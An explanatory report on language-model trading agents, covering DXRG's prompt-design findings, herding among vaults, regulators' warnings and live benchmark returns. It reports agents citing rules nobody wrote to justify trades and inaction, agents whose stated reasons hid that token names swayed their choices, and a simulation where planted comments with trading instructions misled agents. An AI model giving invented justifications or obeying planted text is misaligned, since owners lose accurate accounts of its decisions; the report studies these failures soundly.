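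In one test population, 57 per cent of sell decisions cited a rule that nobody had written, such as "Hierarchy rule #2" or "Rule A". Barton and colleagues attribute this to the prompt, which used law-like wording and included the agent's previous decisions. The model treated those decisions as precedents, so a rule an agent had invented to justify one sale could look real when it made later decisions. DXRG removed the law-like wording, told the model that past decisions were only context, and forbade thresholds and named rules that did not appear in the prompt. The share fell to 3 per cent. Because DXRG made several changes, the figures don't show which mattered most.

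The order of the prompt also mattered. The sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was originally in the eighth paragraph, and agents cited it in 3 per cent of reasoning traces. In the next version, DXRG moved it to the first paragraph, and the share rose to 74 per cent. The model, the market and the wording of the sentence stayed the same. The new version also added some numerical guidance about when to hold back, but the sentence's new position is by far the most likely cause of such a large increase.

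With fees so prominent, many agents stopped trading. Fees were the leading reason for 32.5 per cent of decisions to do nothing. That share fell below 10 per cent after DXRG placed the fee next to the tokens' typical daily price movement of 10 to 50 per cent. Owners could reasonably differ on whether a 2.3 per cent fee should deter their agents from trading, but DXRG decided this for all of them by rearranging paragraphs.

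A similar problem affected the owners' most urgent instructions. The prompt allowed high-priority strategies to override the general guidance on pacing, but this exception came after the guidance. In 68.6 per cent of decisions to do nothing, the agent still held back because of the earlier passage. DXRG responded by putting the exception first.

The numerical guidance failed in a different way. DXRG had given each level of the activity slider a minimum share of turns on which the agent should do nothing, meaning it as a loose guide to pace, but the model treated the numbers as targets. Agents at level 5, the most active setting, traded on 8.3 per cent of their turns, less often than those at level 3 (10.7 per cent) or level 4 (12.9 per cent). The model also treated "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold a third in each token, and some agents kept rebalancing to reach it. DXRG replaced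 the numbers with comparisons, which restored the intended order of activity across the levels.

The most dramatic failure involved a payout rule. DX Terminal Pro periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value, used the money in that token's trading pool to buy the leading token, and compensated holders of the eliminated token from a reserve. During one elimination, the price of the DOGPANTS token crashed, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. Holding could have been better, because anyone who sold gave up the compensation. The agents saw the crash first in their prompt and took it as proof that their investment had failed.

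DXRG rewrote the passage to explain the payout before the crash, without telling the model what to do. In the affected test population, the share of ETH that agents invested rose from 42.9 to 78.0 per cent. The agents became more willing to hold tokens, but they did not necessarily judge the payout correctly.

### Mistakes that continued in live trading

DXRG froze the prompt for the 21-day event, and invented rules reappeared. Barton and colleagues found them in 13.3 per cent of live trades at first and 6.1 per cent three weeks later. They appeared in between 41 and 54 per cent of decisions to do nothing throughout the event. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 3 per cent, which covered only sales by test agents, but they suggest that DXRG had reduced the problem less than its tests implied. Owners are also unlikely to notice when an agent uses an invented rule to justify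 doing nothing, because there is no trade to question.

Memory caused further trouble in DXAP. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a deleted strategy, which it was still citing three weeks later. Others recorded income from funding payments in a simulation that paid none. DX Terminal Pro's prompt had included an instruction to ignore any strategy text outside the current list, which guarded against the first mistake.

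Sometimes the software failed to carry out a sensible request from the model. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new DXAP positions lacked the order meant to close them if the price moved the wrong way, because the software had hit a quota and did not try again.

### How closely agents followed their settings

With the prompt frozen, all five sliders in DX Terminal Pro changed agents' behaviour in the intended direction. Depending on the activity slider, agents traded on 2.8 to 16.8 per cent of their turns, which comes to 8 to 48 trades a day for an agent that took 286 daily turns. The trade-size slider had an even clearer effect, with agents spending about 2 per cent of their available ETH at the lowest setting and 95 per cent at the highest. The sliders for holding time and diversification had weaker effects, partly because DXRG's general safety rules influenced the same decisions.

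In DXAP, each step up the risk slider was associated with 0.425 more leverage on average, or 1.7 more from the bottom of the scale to the top. An agent that would hold positions worth four times its collateral at the lowest setting might hold 5.7 times at the highest. Some of this difference may come from the owners, since people who choose a high risk setting probably also write bolder strategies.

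Barton and colleagues conclude that sliders, displays and order-handling code determine agents' behaviour more than anything in the strategy text. But in their data, where owners named a leverage in their strategy, the agents' actual leverage followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.836 (1 is perfect agreement). The important factor seems to be how precise an instruction is. A number in a sentence can guide a model at least as well as a slider, while an instruction like "be aggressive" leaves the meaning of "aggressive" up to the model.

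Results from DX Terminal Pro are consistent with this. Owners who specified exit conditions or changes to settings finished in profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked their agents to outperform or pick winners. However, owners were not randomly assigned to these groups, and people who write precise instructions may simply understand trading better.

### Why the third name on a list beat the fourth

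Agents also responded to things that no owner had chosen. The DXAP prompt displayed nine of roughly 100 assets: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded. These nine accounted for 46.5 per cent of new positions, compared with 8.9 per cent if agents had picked at random. This doesn't prove that the display caused the choices, because a trader who examined every asset might also prefer those moving most.

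To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared assets just inside the list of gainers with assets just outside it, a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose a school gives extra lessons to every pupil who scores below 50. Pupils who score 49 and 50 are nearly the same, so if those with 49 do much better the following year, the lessons are the likely reason. In DXAP, the third- and fourth-biggest gainers had usually risen by similar amounts, but only the third appeared in the prompt.

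Agents' purchases fell abruptly after third place in the ranking, from 290 to 160. If agents merely favoured big gainers, purchases should have declined gradually. After allowing for the gradual decline, Barton and colleagues estimate that agents chose assets just inside the top three 1.75 times as often as those just outside, with a plausible range of 1.49 to 2.06. The estimate applies only near the cut-off, and it depends somewhat on how the researchers modelled the decline, since there is no rank between three and four. But the drop is large, and it is the best evidence in either paper that a design decision changed what agents bought.

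Even a token's name affected whether models chose it. In a separate test, DXRG kept the market data the same and swapped the tokens' names, using 383 names in 18,560 requests to models. Barton and colleagues report that the models chose tokens named after animals more often than others, but cited the market data in their explanations. An owner reading those explanations would not learn that the name had influenced the purchase.

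### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

DXAP's agents did not borrow less when buying assets with more volatile prices, as a careful trader would. The researchers divided 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how volatile the price had been in the 24 hours before the purchase. Median leverage was 5 in every group, although the typical hourly price move ranged from 0.31 per cent in the calmest group to 1.75 per cent in the most volatile.

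At that leverage, a fall of roughly 20 per cent wipes out the collateral. If hourly moves are independent, a typical daily move is √24, or about 4.9, times the hourly one. The typical daily move is then 1.5 per cent for the least volatile assets and 8.6 per cent for the most volatile. A 20 per cent fall is therefore about 13 times the typical daily move for the least volatile assets, but little more than twice that for the most volatile. The simulation liquidated 0.7 per cent of positions in the least volatile group and 4.3 per cent in the most volatile. Agents also tended to take larger positions in the more volatile assets, with a median of $5,000 instead of $3,500.

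Whether this went against the owners' wishes depends on what they had asked for. An agent told to use a leverage of five followed its instructions. But an owner who set the risk slider to 2 presumably wanted a low risk of losing money, and steady leverage made that risk vary greatly from one asset to the next.

DXRG tried to make the agents more careful by having the model calculate and state how far the price could move before a position was liquidated. Agents did this for 45 per cent of new positions, but they chose the same sizes as when they didn't. The simulation later liquidated 5.8 per cent of the positions with a stated distance and 1.2 per cent of the others. Barton and colleagues think agents tended to state the distance when they were already planning an aggressive trade, so the calculation probably didn't cause the extra liquidations. It didn't appear to prevent liquidations either.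 The researchers now recommend that code set the leverage according to volatility, which would replace a written instruction with an enforced limit.

The owners' initial choices mattered much more. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 came from agents that used a momentum strategy, which buys assets whose prices are already moving, at the highest trading frequency setting. These agents held only about 11 per cent of the positions. None of the 411 momentum positions at lower frequency settings were liquidated.

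### When a slider and a strategy conflict

An owner might set the trading activity slider to 1 but write, "Never miss a chance to buy." DX Terminal Pro's prompt ranked the inputs for such conflicts. Enforced limits came first, then high-priority strategies that called for a specific action now, medium-priority strategies, the sliders, and low-priority suggestions. On paper, an owner's written instructions therefore often outranked the sliders.

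Barton and colleagues nevertheless describe the sliders as overriding the text. They cite agents at the lowest activity setting, which traded on 3.95 per cent of turns when the strategy text was insistent and 1.51 per cent when it was not. For an agent that took 286 turns a day, that is about 11 trades a day instead of 4. The text had an effect, but the agents still traded far less than the 48 times a day associated with the top of the slider.

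The two accounts are compatible if most of the insistent text was general encouragement. The prompt ranked a specific order such as "Buy FEET now" above the sliders, but "Trade more" gives the model nothing definite to carry out, so the slider could still determine how often it traded. This remains a guess without a breakdown of the text by priority.

In DXAP, agents usually followed the written strategy when it conflicted with the slider settings. They traded far more often than the frequency slider indicated whenever the strategy called for it. An owner who moved between the two systems with the same settings and strategy could therefore get opposite results, without a warning from either system.

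There is a case for giving precedence to either the slider or the written strategy. The slider has a definite position, and owners tend to regard it as a commitment, but the written strategy gives more detail about what the owner wants. Barton and colleagues suggest that the software catch contradictions before trading begins, such as when an owner asks to hold a token permanently but sets the slider for short holding times. That seems better than either rule of precedence, because only the owner knows which instruction was the mistake.

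### How 1,544 vaults bought the same token

On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of DX Terminal Pro's 3,454 active vaults bought FEET within one hour. The agents could not message each other, but their prompts drew on the same market data. Each purchase increased the trading volume and momentum shown in later prompts, which gave the next agents a reason to buy. At the peak, agents made 441 purchases in a minute. Each agent had 12 to 15 turns per hour, so roughly 700 to 860 agents would have had a turn in an average minute, and between half and two-thirds of those agents may have been buying FEET.

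The researchers also counted 3,878 occasions on which at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes. That threshold is low. If half of the roughly 300,000 onchain actions were sales, spread evenly over 12 tokens and 21 days, about four vaults would have sold each token every ten minutes. The POOPCOIN episode is more striking, with 438 sales a median of 9.5 seconds apart.

The vaults' holdings also became more alike. The average overlap between two vaults, measured as the number of tokens both held divided by the number either held, rose from 0.304 to 0.473. The game's rules caused some of that increase, because eliminations left fewer tokens to choose from and moved compensated holders into the leading token.

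Barton and colleagues do not claim to know what caused the rushes. A shared model and a shared prompt probably contributed, but human traders also rush into memecoins, and there was no comparison group of people trading the same tokens. A rush also does not show that the agents disobeyed, because if hundreds of owners ask for tokens with momentum, their agents can cause a rush by following instructions correctly.

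### Could similar agents destabilise a larger market?

Many agents run on the same few models, which could cause problems in larger markets. Agents with similar models and similar news may reach similar decisions, and if they control enough money, they will move the price when they all trade at once. Borrowed money makes this worse, because a falling price forces liquidations, which add to the selling. *Agentic Trading* (2026) suggests that many agents' automatic stop orders could also go off together, but presents this as plausible rather than observed. DXRG recommends attaching a stop order to every new position. That may protect a single account, but if thousands of agents set their stops at the same distance from the entry price, the stops could all trigger in the same fall.

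Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why adding more agents may not help. They consider the part of each agent's trading that the gap between the price and the asset's true value does not explain. If this part has variance σ² for each of N agents, and an average correlation of ρ between agents, the variance of the group's average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

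The first term shrinks as the group grows, because independent mistakes cancel out, but the second does not. In a test with seven models, the variance for a single model was 0.021, of which 0.010 would never cancel. A very large group of such models would therefore still have about half the variance of a single model, while a large group of independent traders would have almost none.

The correlation was stronger between more capable models, and it made no significant difference whether the same company had developed both. The seven models form only 21 pairs, and the same models appear in several pairs, so this is fairly weak evidence of a general trend.

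Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which model-based agents gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When given accurate information, the agents pushed the price towards the true value. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When only agents were trading, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, moved the price in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time, less often than chance. The test was harsh, since the comments included instructions to trade on the lower value and no trader had better information. In a real market, someone who knew the true value could profit by buying from the misled agents.

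The rush into FEET is weak evidence about larger markets because every vault ran the same model with the same prompt template, whereas traders elsewhere use different models and software. Different models may still make similar mistakes, however. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) cites research in which ten forecasting models were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

Agents that share a model don't necessarily make the same trades either. DXRG gave models each situation three times and removed the option of doing nothing. The two Qwen models it tested changed the asset or the direction of the trade in about 90 to 95 per cent of situations, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 35 per cent. Owners of identical agents could therefore end up with quite different positions, at least when no choice stands out. Trades may vary much less when there is a dramatic price rise, as with FEET.

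The market also had only 12 tokens, and the agents' money might spread out more if there were thousands. Barton and colleagues expect it to concentrate instead, because traders who can't examine every asset start with those that catch their attention. The display effect in DXAP supports their view, since nearly half of all new positions were in nine of about 100 assets. DX Terminal Pro's agents also traded only about $20 million in three weeks, and a rush of that size would hardly move the price of a major currency or share.

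In total, 92.9 per cent of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the same token. The researchers credit the owners' different settings, strategies and holdings, which made one model act differently. This is reasonable, but the measure is generous because a period with 440 purchases and one sale counts as two-sided. Busy periods contain most of the trades and will nearly always include at least one sale.

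Agents might even make markets calmer if they replace people who herd more. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. Other simulations have produced bubbles. The survey found no study that applied standard measures of herding to live trading by agents, and it considers the question open. That seems right, because the FEET episode shows that agents can herd with real money, but not how often they would do so in a market with many models and human traders.

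### What financial authorities have said

Regulators raised the possibility of herding before agents did much trading. In February 2025, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrate risk, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025). Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports that in October 2025, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, but he named herding as a possible future risk.

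Authorities were also poorly placed to detect whether AI was making firms' trades more alike. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) drew on a survey with 28 responses, nearly all from national authorities. Most of them collected data on AI use, but few collected any on this effect.

The Financial Policy Committee reviewed the evidence again in March 2026 and saw little sign that financial firms were using advanced AI for their core trading and investment decisions, partly because firms considered it too unpredictable (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). The committee expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly, and asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. Its assessment concerned established firms, so it reveals little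 about individuals who let agents trade crypto.

The Bank then began testing for the problem. In April it rejected lawmakers' description of its approach as "wait-and-see". Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) quoted its plan to study herding that could deepen a sell-off. In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers while central banks observe them.

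The warnings became more frequent in November 2026. Hall now warned that agents might collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that four days later Barr, by then a Federal Reserve governor, again raised concerns, citing traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the Financial Policy Committee examined the same risk in its November assessment.

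These statements describe what could happen, and none of them identifies a market disturbance that agents have caused. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed named AI as a significant risk to the financial system. This widely quoted figure is easy to misread as a measure of concern about trading agents. The contacts cited cyberattacks, the complicated financing of AI companies and a possible fall in those companies' earnings. Barr himself added the concern about herding by trading agents.

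In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) suggested that markets might need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop all trading if faulty models caused a collapse. She also raised the idea of building public policy aims into the agents' own objectives. A halt is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the models, but it needs an operator with the power to close the market. A stock exchange can do this, but usually no one can close the blockchain pools in which 1,544 vaults bought FEET.

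## Whether trading agents make money and whether they trade on their own

Promoters of trading agents tend to claim both that the agents make a profit and that they trade without human help. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a person can place winning trades from a wallet that carries an agent's name. There is plenty of evidence on profit, most of it unfavourable. There is less evidence on autonomy, because outsiders can often see a trade but can rarely tell whether a person or the agent decided on it.

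### What the vaults returned

Barton and colleagues report that the median vault in DX Terminal Pro, the 21-day memecoin contest, returned 0.492 times its owner's stake, a loss of about half. They found that 16.2 per cent of vaults finished in profit. Yet owners as a group deposited 4,984 ETH and withdrew 4,589, or 92 per cent.

The two results are compatible because the median counts every vault once, whatever its size. For example, if nine owners deposit 0.1 ETH each and get half back, while a tenth deposits 9.1 ETH and gets back 8.75, the median owner loses half but the ten together recover 92 per cent. Owners could also withdraw ETH that their agents had never spent, which raises the total recovered without any successful trading.

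The most profitable group was the 87 owners who used only the sliders and never chatted with their agents. About 41 per cent of them made money, but that is only about 36 vaults, and these owners may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### What a 2.3 per cent fee can do

The 2.3 per cent fee left 0.977 of the money after each swap. A round trip is two swaps, a purchase and a sale, so an agent that trades its whole balance at constant prices has 0.977²ⁿ of it left after n round trips. After 15 round trips, it has 0.977³⁰, or about half.

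This is very close to the median result, but it doesn't show that fees caused the median loss. Most agents did not trade their whole balance each time. A round trip with a fifth of the balance costs about 0.9 per cent of the total, so an agent would need 76 round trips to lose half its balance to fees. The average vault took 86 onchain actions, enough for 43 round trips if all of them were swaps. It would have had to trade about 35 per cent of its balance each time to lose half its money this way.

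The totals suggest that fees took a smaller share of deposits. The agents traded about $20 million, so fees came to roughly $460,000, or $92 for each ETH deposited. At an assumed price of $2,000 per ETH, that is less than 5 per cent of the deposits. Fees could still have halved the value of many small vaults if those vaults traded far more, relative to their size, than the average. But a collapsing memecoin can also halve a vault's value in one trade, and it's impossible to tell from these figures which caused the losses.

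### The later fleet and ordinary traders

Agents on DXAP, the same company's later system, also lost money, although its fees were much lower. Their closed trades from 8 June to 26 July 2026 lost $217,000 at a uniform fee of 0.055 per cent on each purchase or sale, and would have lost $148,000 without fees. Most of these trades were in paper accounts.

Barton and colleagues also compared the agents with individual traders on Hyperliquid.

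| Period ending 15 August 2026 | DXAP agents | Retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Round trips that made money, over four days | 41% of 353 | 50% of 16,009 |
| Median return per round trip, over four days | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Median holding time, over four days | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| Accounts in profit, over a week | 15% of 117 | 53% of 4,828 |
| New positions that bet on a rising price | About 78% | About 60% |

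The agents did worse on every measure of profit, but the comparison covers very little time. If the 353 round trips were independent, the 41 per cent would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, and a nine-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance. But trades made on the same day share the same market, and Barton and colleagues warn that ignoring this makes error margins about 2.5 times too narrow. With that correction, the gap is less than 1.5 standard errors. The agents also bet more heavily on rising prices and used more leverage, so a few days of falling prices would have hurt them more. The retail traders came from a leaderboard, which may leave out people who had already given up.

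The losses over seven weeks are better evidence that the agents had no edge. On 12 July, no DXAP user was ahead overall. Within a day, 43.2 per cent of positions moved at least 3 per cent in the agent's favour, but about half of those still closed at a loss. Barton and colleagues calculated that automatic orders to sell after a 2 per cent loss or a 4 per cent gain would have improved the average result per position by 0.39 percentage points, but none of the 16 exit rules they tested would have made the trades profitable.

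### Live contests with the models of 2025

DXRG's agents mostly ran on Qwen models, so their losses could reflect a poor choice of model. Three studies have compared several models at live prices, which also ensures that the outcomes were not in any model's training data. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave each of 21 models one portfolio of American stocks and another of Polymarket contracts. *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5, on American stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent Market Arena, where five models in four agent designs made a daily decision about each of two stocks and two cryptocurrencies.

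| Contest and market | Dates in 2025 | Return from holding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveTradeBench, American stocks | 18 August to 24 October | Not in the results table | All 21 models gained, by 1.8% to 6.3% |
| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | 18 August to 24 October | Not in the results table | 17 of 21 models lost |
| AI-Trader, American stocks | 1 October to 7 November | +1.87% | 3 of 6 models did better |
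| AI-Trader, Chinese stocks | 1 October to 7 November | +1.65% | None of 6 did better |
| AI-Trader, crypto | 1 to 14 November | −14.30% | 1 of 6 did better |
| Agent Market Arena, Tesla | 1 August to 30 September | +46.88% | None of 20 combinations did better |
| Agent Market Arena, BioMarin | 1 August to 30 September | −6.89% | 16 of 20 did better |
| Agent Market Arena, bitcoin | 1 August to 30 September | +0.66% | 2 of 20 did better |
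| Agent Market Arena, ether | 1 August to 30 September | +18.56% | 5 of 20 did better |

A gain means little unless it exceeds what the owner could have earned by buying and holding the same assets. LiveTradeBench's stock results lack that comparison, so the 21 gains may only reflect a rising market. LiveTradeBench also tested whether the timing of decisions mattered by replaying the portfolios with a delay. Delays lowered returns on Polymarket by about 2 percentage points, while a two-day delay very slightly improved returns on stocks.

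The models tested in AI-Trader beat their baseline in four of 18 attempts. MiniMax-M2 gained 9.56 per cent on American stocks in five weeks but trailed the index in the other two markets.

Qian and colleagues conclude that agents "consistently outperform" buying and holding, but the agents earned higher returns in 23 of the 80 combinations of model, agent design and asset. Sixteen of those 23 involved BioMarin, the only one of the four assets that fell, so an agent that never bought it would also have beaten holding it. Some combinations took less risk for their return. For example, GPT-4.1 in one design earned slightly less on Tesla than holding would have, but its largest loss along the way was smaller. The study's formula for returns leaves out trading costs, which favours agents that trade often.

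One design in that arena, HedgeFundAgent, earned exactly the same return on each asset whichever of the five models it used. Qian and colleagues describe the design as robust to the choice of model, but the identical returns could also mean that the models' answers made no difference to its trades.

### Contests with real money

Alpha Arena is probably the best-known contest of this kind. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) explains that the American laboratory Nof1 gives several leading models real money, lets them trade without human intervention and publishes their profits and losses. Barton and colleagues report that six models received $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid, and that the contest does not publish the internal records needed to explain the results. On 30 November 2025 the arena held $42,400, less than the original $60,000. These figures don't give a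 rate of return, because Nof1 may have moved money in or out between the two seasons.

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, $10,000 each in real money to trade on the American prediction market Kalshi. The models traded autonomously for 57 days from 12 January 2026. People monitored the system but could not override a trade. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0 to 30.8 per cent, and the models that did more research did no better.

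The same models also traded on Polymarket for the last month and lost only 1.1 per cent on average. They could search the whole exchange there, whereas on Kalshi they chose from a fixed list. The difference in losses may be due to better choices, the prices on offer or caution, as one of the six models made no trades on Polymarket.

### What newer models change

Models have since become much better at forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best forecasting bots finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of professional forecasters, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20.03 points. Results from older models may therefore understate what current agents can do.

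Forecasting well isn't enough to make money. A trader who correctly gives an event a 70 per cent chance gains nothing, on average, by paying 70 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens. To profit, the trader has to find a price that is wrong by more than the cost of trading.

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, in a backtest, which replays past prices and news. The models traded 56 large American stocks through the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the period from 2 January to 11 November 2026. In runs of the 2026 period that hid company names and dates, the models' average returns ranged from −0.6 to 8.1 per cent. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 index gained 12.1 per cent, and a simple rule for following price trends gained 19.0 per cent.

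The agents lost less than the market in 2022, but they also kept more than half their money out of stocks. To separate choosing good stocks from merely holding more or fewer of them, Wang fitted each run to an equation of this form:

return above cash = α + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + error

The b terms measure how strongly a portfolio moved with the whole market, small companies, growth stocks and recent winners. Alpha (α) is the return that these exposures don't explain, so skill at picking stocks should appear there. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. A single run is a weak test because its alpha has a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year. The average alpha over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3 per cent a year, with a plausible range from −4.7 to 0.1.

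A second test replaced each stock the agents traded with a random one from the same sector on the same day. The agents' decisions ranked, on average, at the 54th percentile of the random substitutes, where 50 means no skill. The agents also mistimed the market in 2020, holding 69 per cent of their money in stocks at the February peak, 14 per cent at the March low and only 42 per cent at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

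Backtests often overstate an agent's returns, which makes these poor results more convincing. When Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how stocks had moved in 2022, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, so it had memorized much of the period. News can also leak future information into a backtest. A simple rule that traded on company headlines earned 0.32 per cent per trade when the test matched news to prices by date, but lost 0.067 per cent when it could use each headline only after publication. Many headlines had come out after the market closed, so matching by date let the rule trade on them before they were published.

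Wang's results also show that one contest is weak evidence of which model trades best. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were just 8.7 points apart. Alpha Arena's ranking has the same weakness if each model trades a single account.

The study covers only weekly decisions about large companies, and its newest models were small or mid-size, so stronger models might do better. DXRG's own comparison gives some reason to doubt that. In June 2026, DXRG replayed 416 situations with three models, including Claude Fable 5, and measured how far each choice fell short of the best available one. The three models scored almost the same, although Claude Fable 5 cost $203.61 to run and qwen3.7-plus cost $8.25. However, the situations came from only seven days, and a replay can't show what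 a model would earn over months.

Some agents have beaten the market in 2026. *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) reports that its agent gained 13.51 per cent after fees on Tesla in live trading in Agent Market Arena between 11 May and 26 June, while the share price fell 14.7 per cent. The agent therefore did better than it could have by staying in cash. But the result covers one stock over less than seven weeks, and the agent finished first among all those submitted, so its return probably reflects luck as well as skill.

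### The $115,000 week

Luck and selection matter even more in the stories that circulate online, such as an agent's reported profit of $115,000 in a week on Polymarket. A wallet's public record shows what it bought, what it paid and what it received, but not whether the owner ran other wallets that lost money, or whether a language model, a conventional bot or a person placed the bets. Without the agent's own logs, the record can't establish that an agent made the profit.

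Some profitable strategies need no language model. A YES token and a NO token for the same Polymarket question always pay out a total of one dollar, so a program that buys both for 98 cents, including fees, earns two cents. The program has to be fast, but it doesn't have to predict the outcome.

Raven-Agent is a better-documented case, and a much more modest one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, published its code and its Polymarket account, which had gained $53.92 over 20 predictions. A language model can estimate the probability of each event, but fixed code chooses the bets and sets their size. If the model's probability is p, the price is q and the agent has W dollars, the basic stake is

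¼ × (p − q) / (1 − q) × W.

With a probability of 0.70, a price of 0.60 and $1,000, the stake is $62.50, unless another limit reduces it.

The researchers then applied different betting rules to the same archived forecasts. Betting a fixed $10 on every forecast that looked profitable lost 10.7 per cent of the money staked. Betting more when the forecast was further from the market price lost 55.5 per cent, which suggests that the largest disagreements were often the model's mistakes. Raven-Agent's full set of rules gained 15.9 per cent, though on only 42 bets and in a test by the researchers who designed it. Still, because the same forecasts produced both a heavy loss and a profit, it would be misleading to credit the gain to the language model alone.

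*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more striking return, to which a model may have contributed even less. The system's paper-trading account gained 34.5 per cent between 11 March and 28 August 2026, compared with 14.4 per cent for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, though with a larger fall along the way. The system combines language-model analysts with rule-based trading, but the account ran "with deterministic fallbacks", which apparently means that fixed code made the judgements in place of the models.

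Even when an agent really traded on its own and made money, we may be hearing about it only because it was one of the few that won. If 1,024 people each stake $100 on a fair coin and bet everything again after each win, on average one of them wins ten times in a row and ends up with $102,400, while the other 1,023 lose their $100. If only the winner posts a screenshot, the method looks remarkable even though the result was luck.

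Reporting only a benchmark's best model can mislead. On Polymarket, LiveTradeBench's best model gained 20.5 per cent, while the median model lost 22.4 per cent. The choice of date can also mislead. In Prediction Arena, one of xAI's Grok models was 15.5 per cent ahead on 6 February 2026 but 20.0 per cent behind by 9 March.

### Who started the trade?

Yu and colleagues surveyed agents in decentralised finance (DeFi), financial services that run on public blockchains. They found 1,035 projects offering an investment or trading agent among 1,900 crypto projects tagged as AI, and selected ten for closer study. Only three of the ten (Axelrod, Eliza and Alpha Arena) actively traded pooled funds. Two put money into passive strategies such as lending and staking, and five gave advice or simulated trades.

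The paper concludes that the vast majority of such agents don't trade autonomously, but its sample can't establish this because the researchers chose large projects of different kinds rather than selecting at random. The count also describes what the projects did with money better than how independently they did it, since a passive strategy can run unattended too.

Four of the ten, including all three active traders, had public blockchain addresses that outsiders could audit. The researchers still could not tell whether software had started a given transaction or a person had signed it by hand.

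Interviews with developers suggest that trading agents have limited autonomy. ElizaOS's team said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. The team behind Virtuals, a platform where people had launched over 17,000 agents by September 2025, said that few of them were advanced enough to execute trades independently. Neither company had an obvious reason to play down its product, which makes the statements more credible. But they are the impressions of two teams, and they predate the agents that brokers and exchanges introduced in 2026.

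DX Terminal Pro provides stronger evidence of autonomy than a wallet address can. Owners couldn't buy tokens directly, so the purchases recorded onchain can't be ones they secretly made by hand. The record doesn't rule out purchases by DXRG's employees, but 300,000 actions in 21 days is about ten a minute, day and night, which makes manual trading implausible. DXRG's logs also connect the model's answers to the trades, though outsiders have to trust that the logs are complete.

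Yu and colleagues suggest ways to reduce that need for trust. An agent could publish signed records that link each decision to a trade, or run in protected hardware that certifies which program produced the transaction. Either would help show that the declared software made the trade, but would not reveal whether a person had privately told it what to buy unless the record also covered its instructions.

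### Treasuries that gained and holders who lost

People describing an agent's profit can also confuse its treasury with its token. Many crypto agents have both a treasury, which holds the assets that the project manages, and their own token, which the public can buy and sell. Buying the token doesn't necessarily give the holder a share of the treasury.

Yu and colleagues examined 11 projects on the Solana blockchain. By the end of February 2026, the projects' treasuries had a combined net gain of $34.3 million, while the 925,323 wallets that had held their tokens had a combined net loss of $191.7 million. The tokens of the best-known project, ai16z (later renamed ElizaOS), were worth $2.7 billion at their peak, but its treasury never exceeded $23 million. People who bought near the peak paid over $100 for each dollar in the treasury, so even excellent trading could hardly have justified the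 price.

The treasury figure is weak evidence of trading skill. It includes unrealised gains, calculated by valuing unsold tokens at the latest market price. The treasuries held many small tokens whose price would probably fall if anyone sold a large amount. The calculation also treats gifted tokens as purchases, so a later rise in their price counts as an investment gain.

About 62 per cent of holders' wallets lost money, and the top 1 per cent of the profitable ones took 81.4 per cent of all gains. Holders' total gains and losses depend mainly on when they bought and sold. Truth Terminal's holders had a net gain as a group although its treasury had lost money, and Aiccelerate DAO's holders lost heavily although its treasury had gained.

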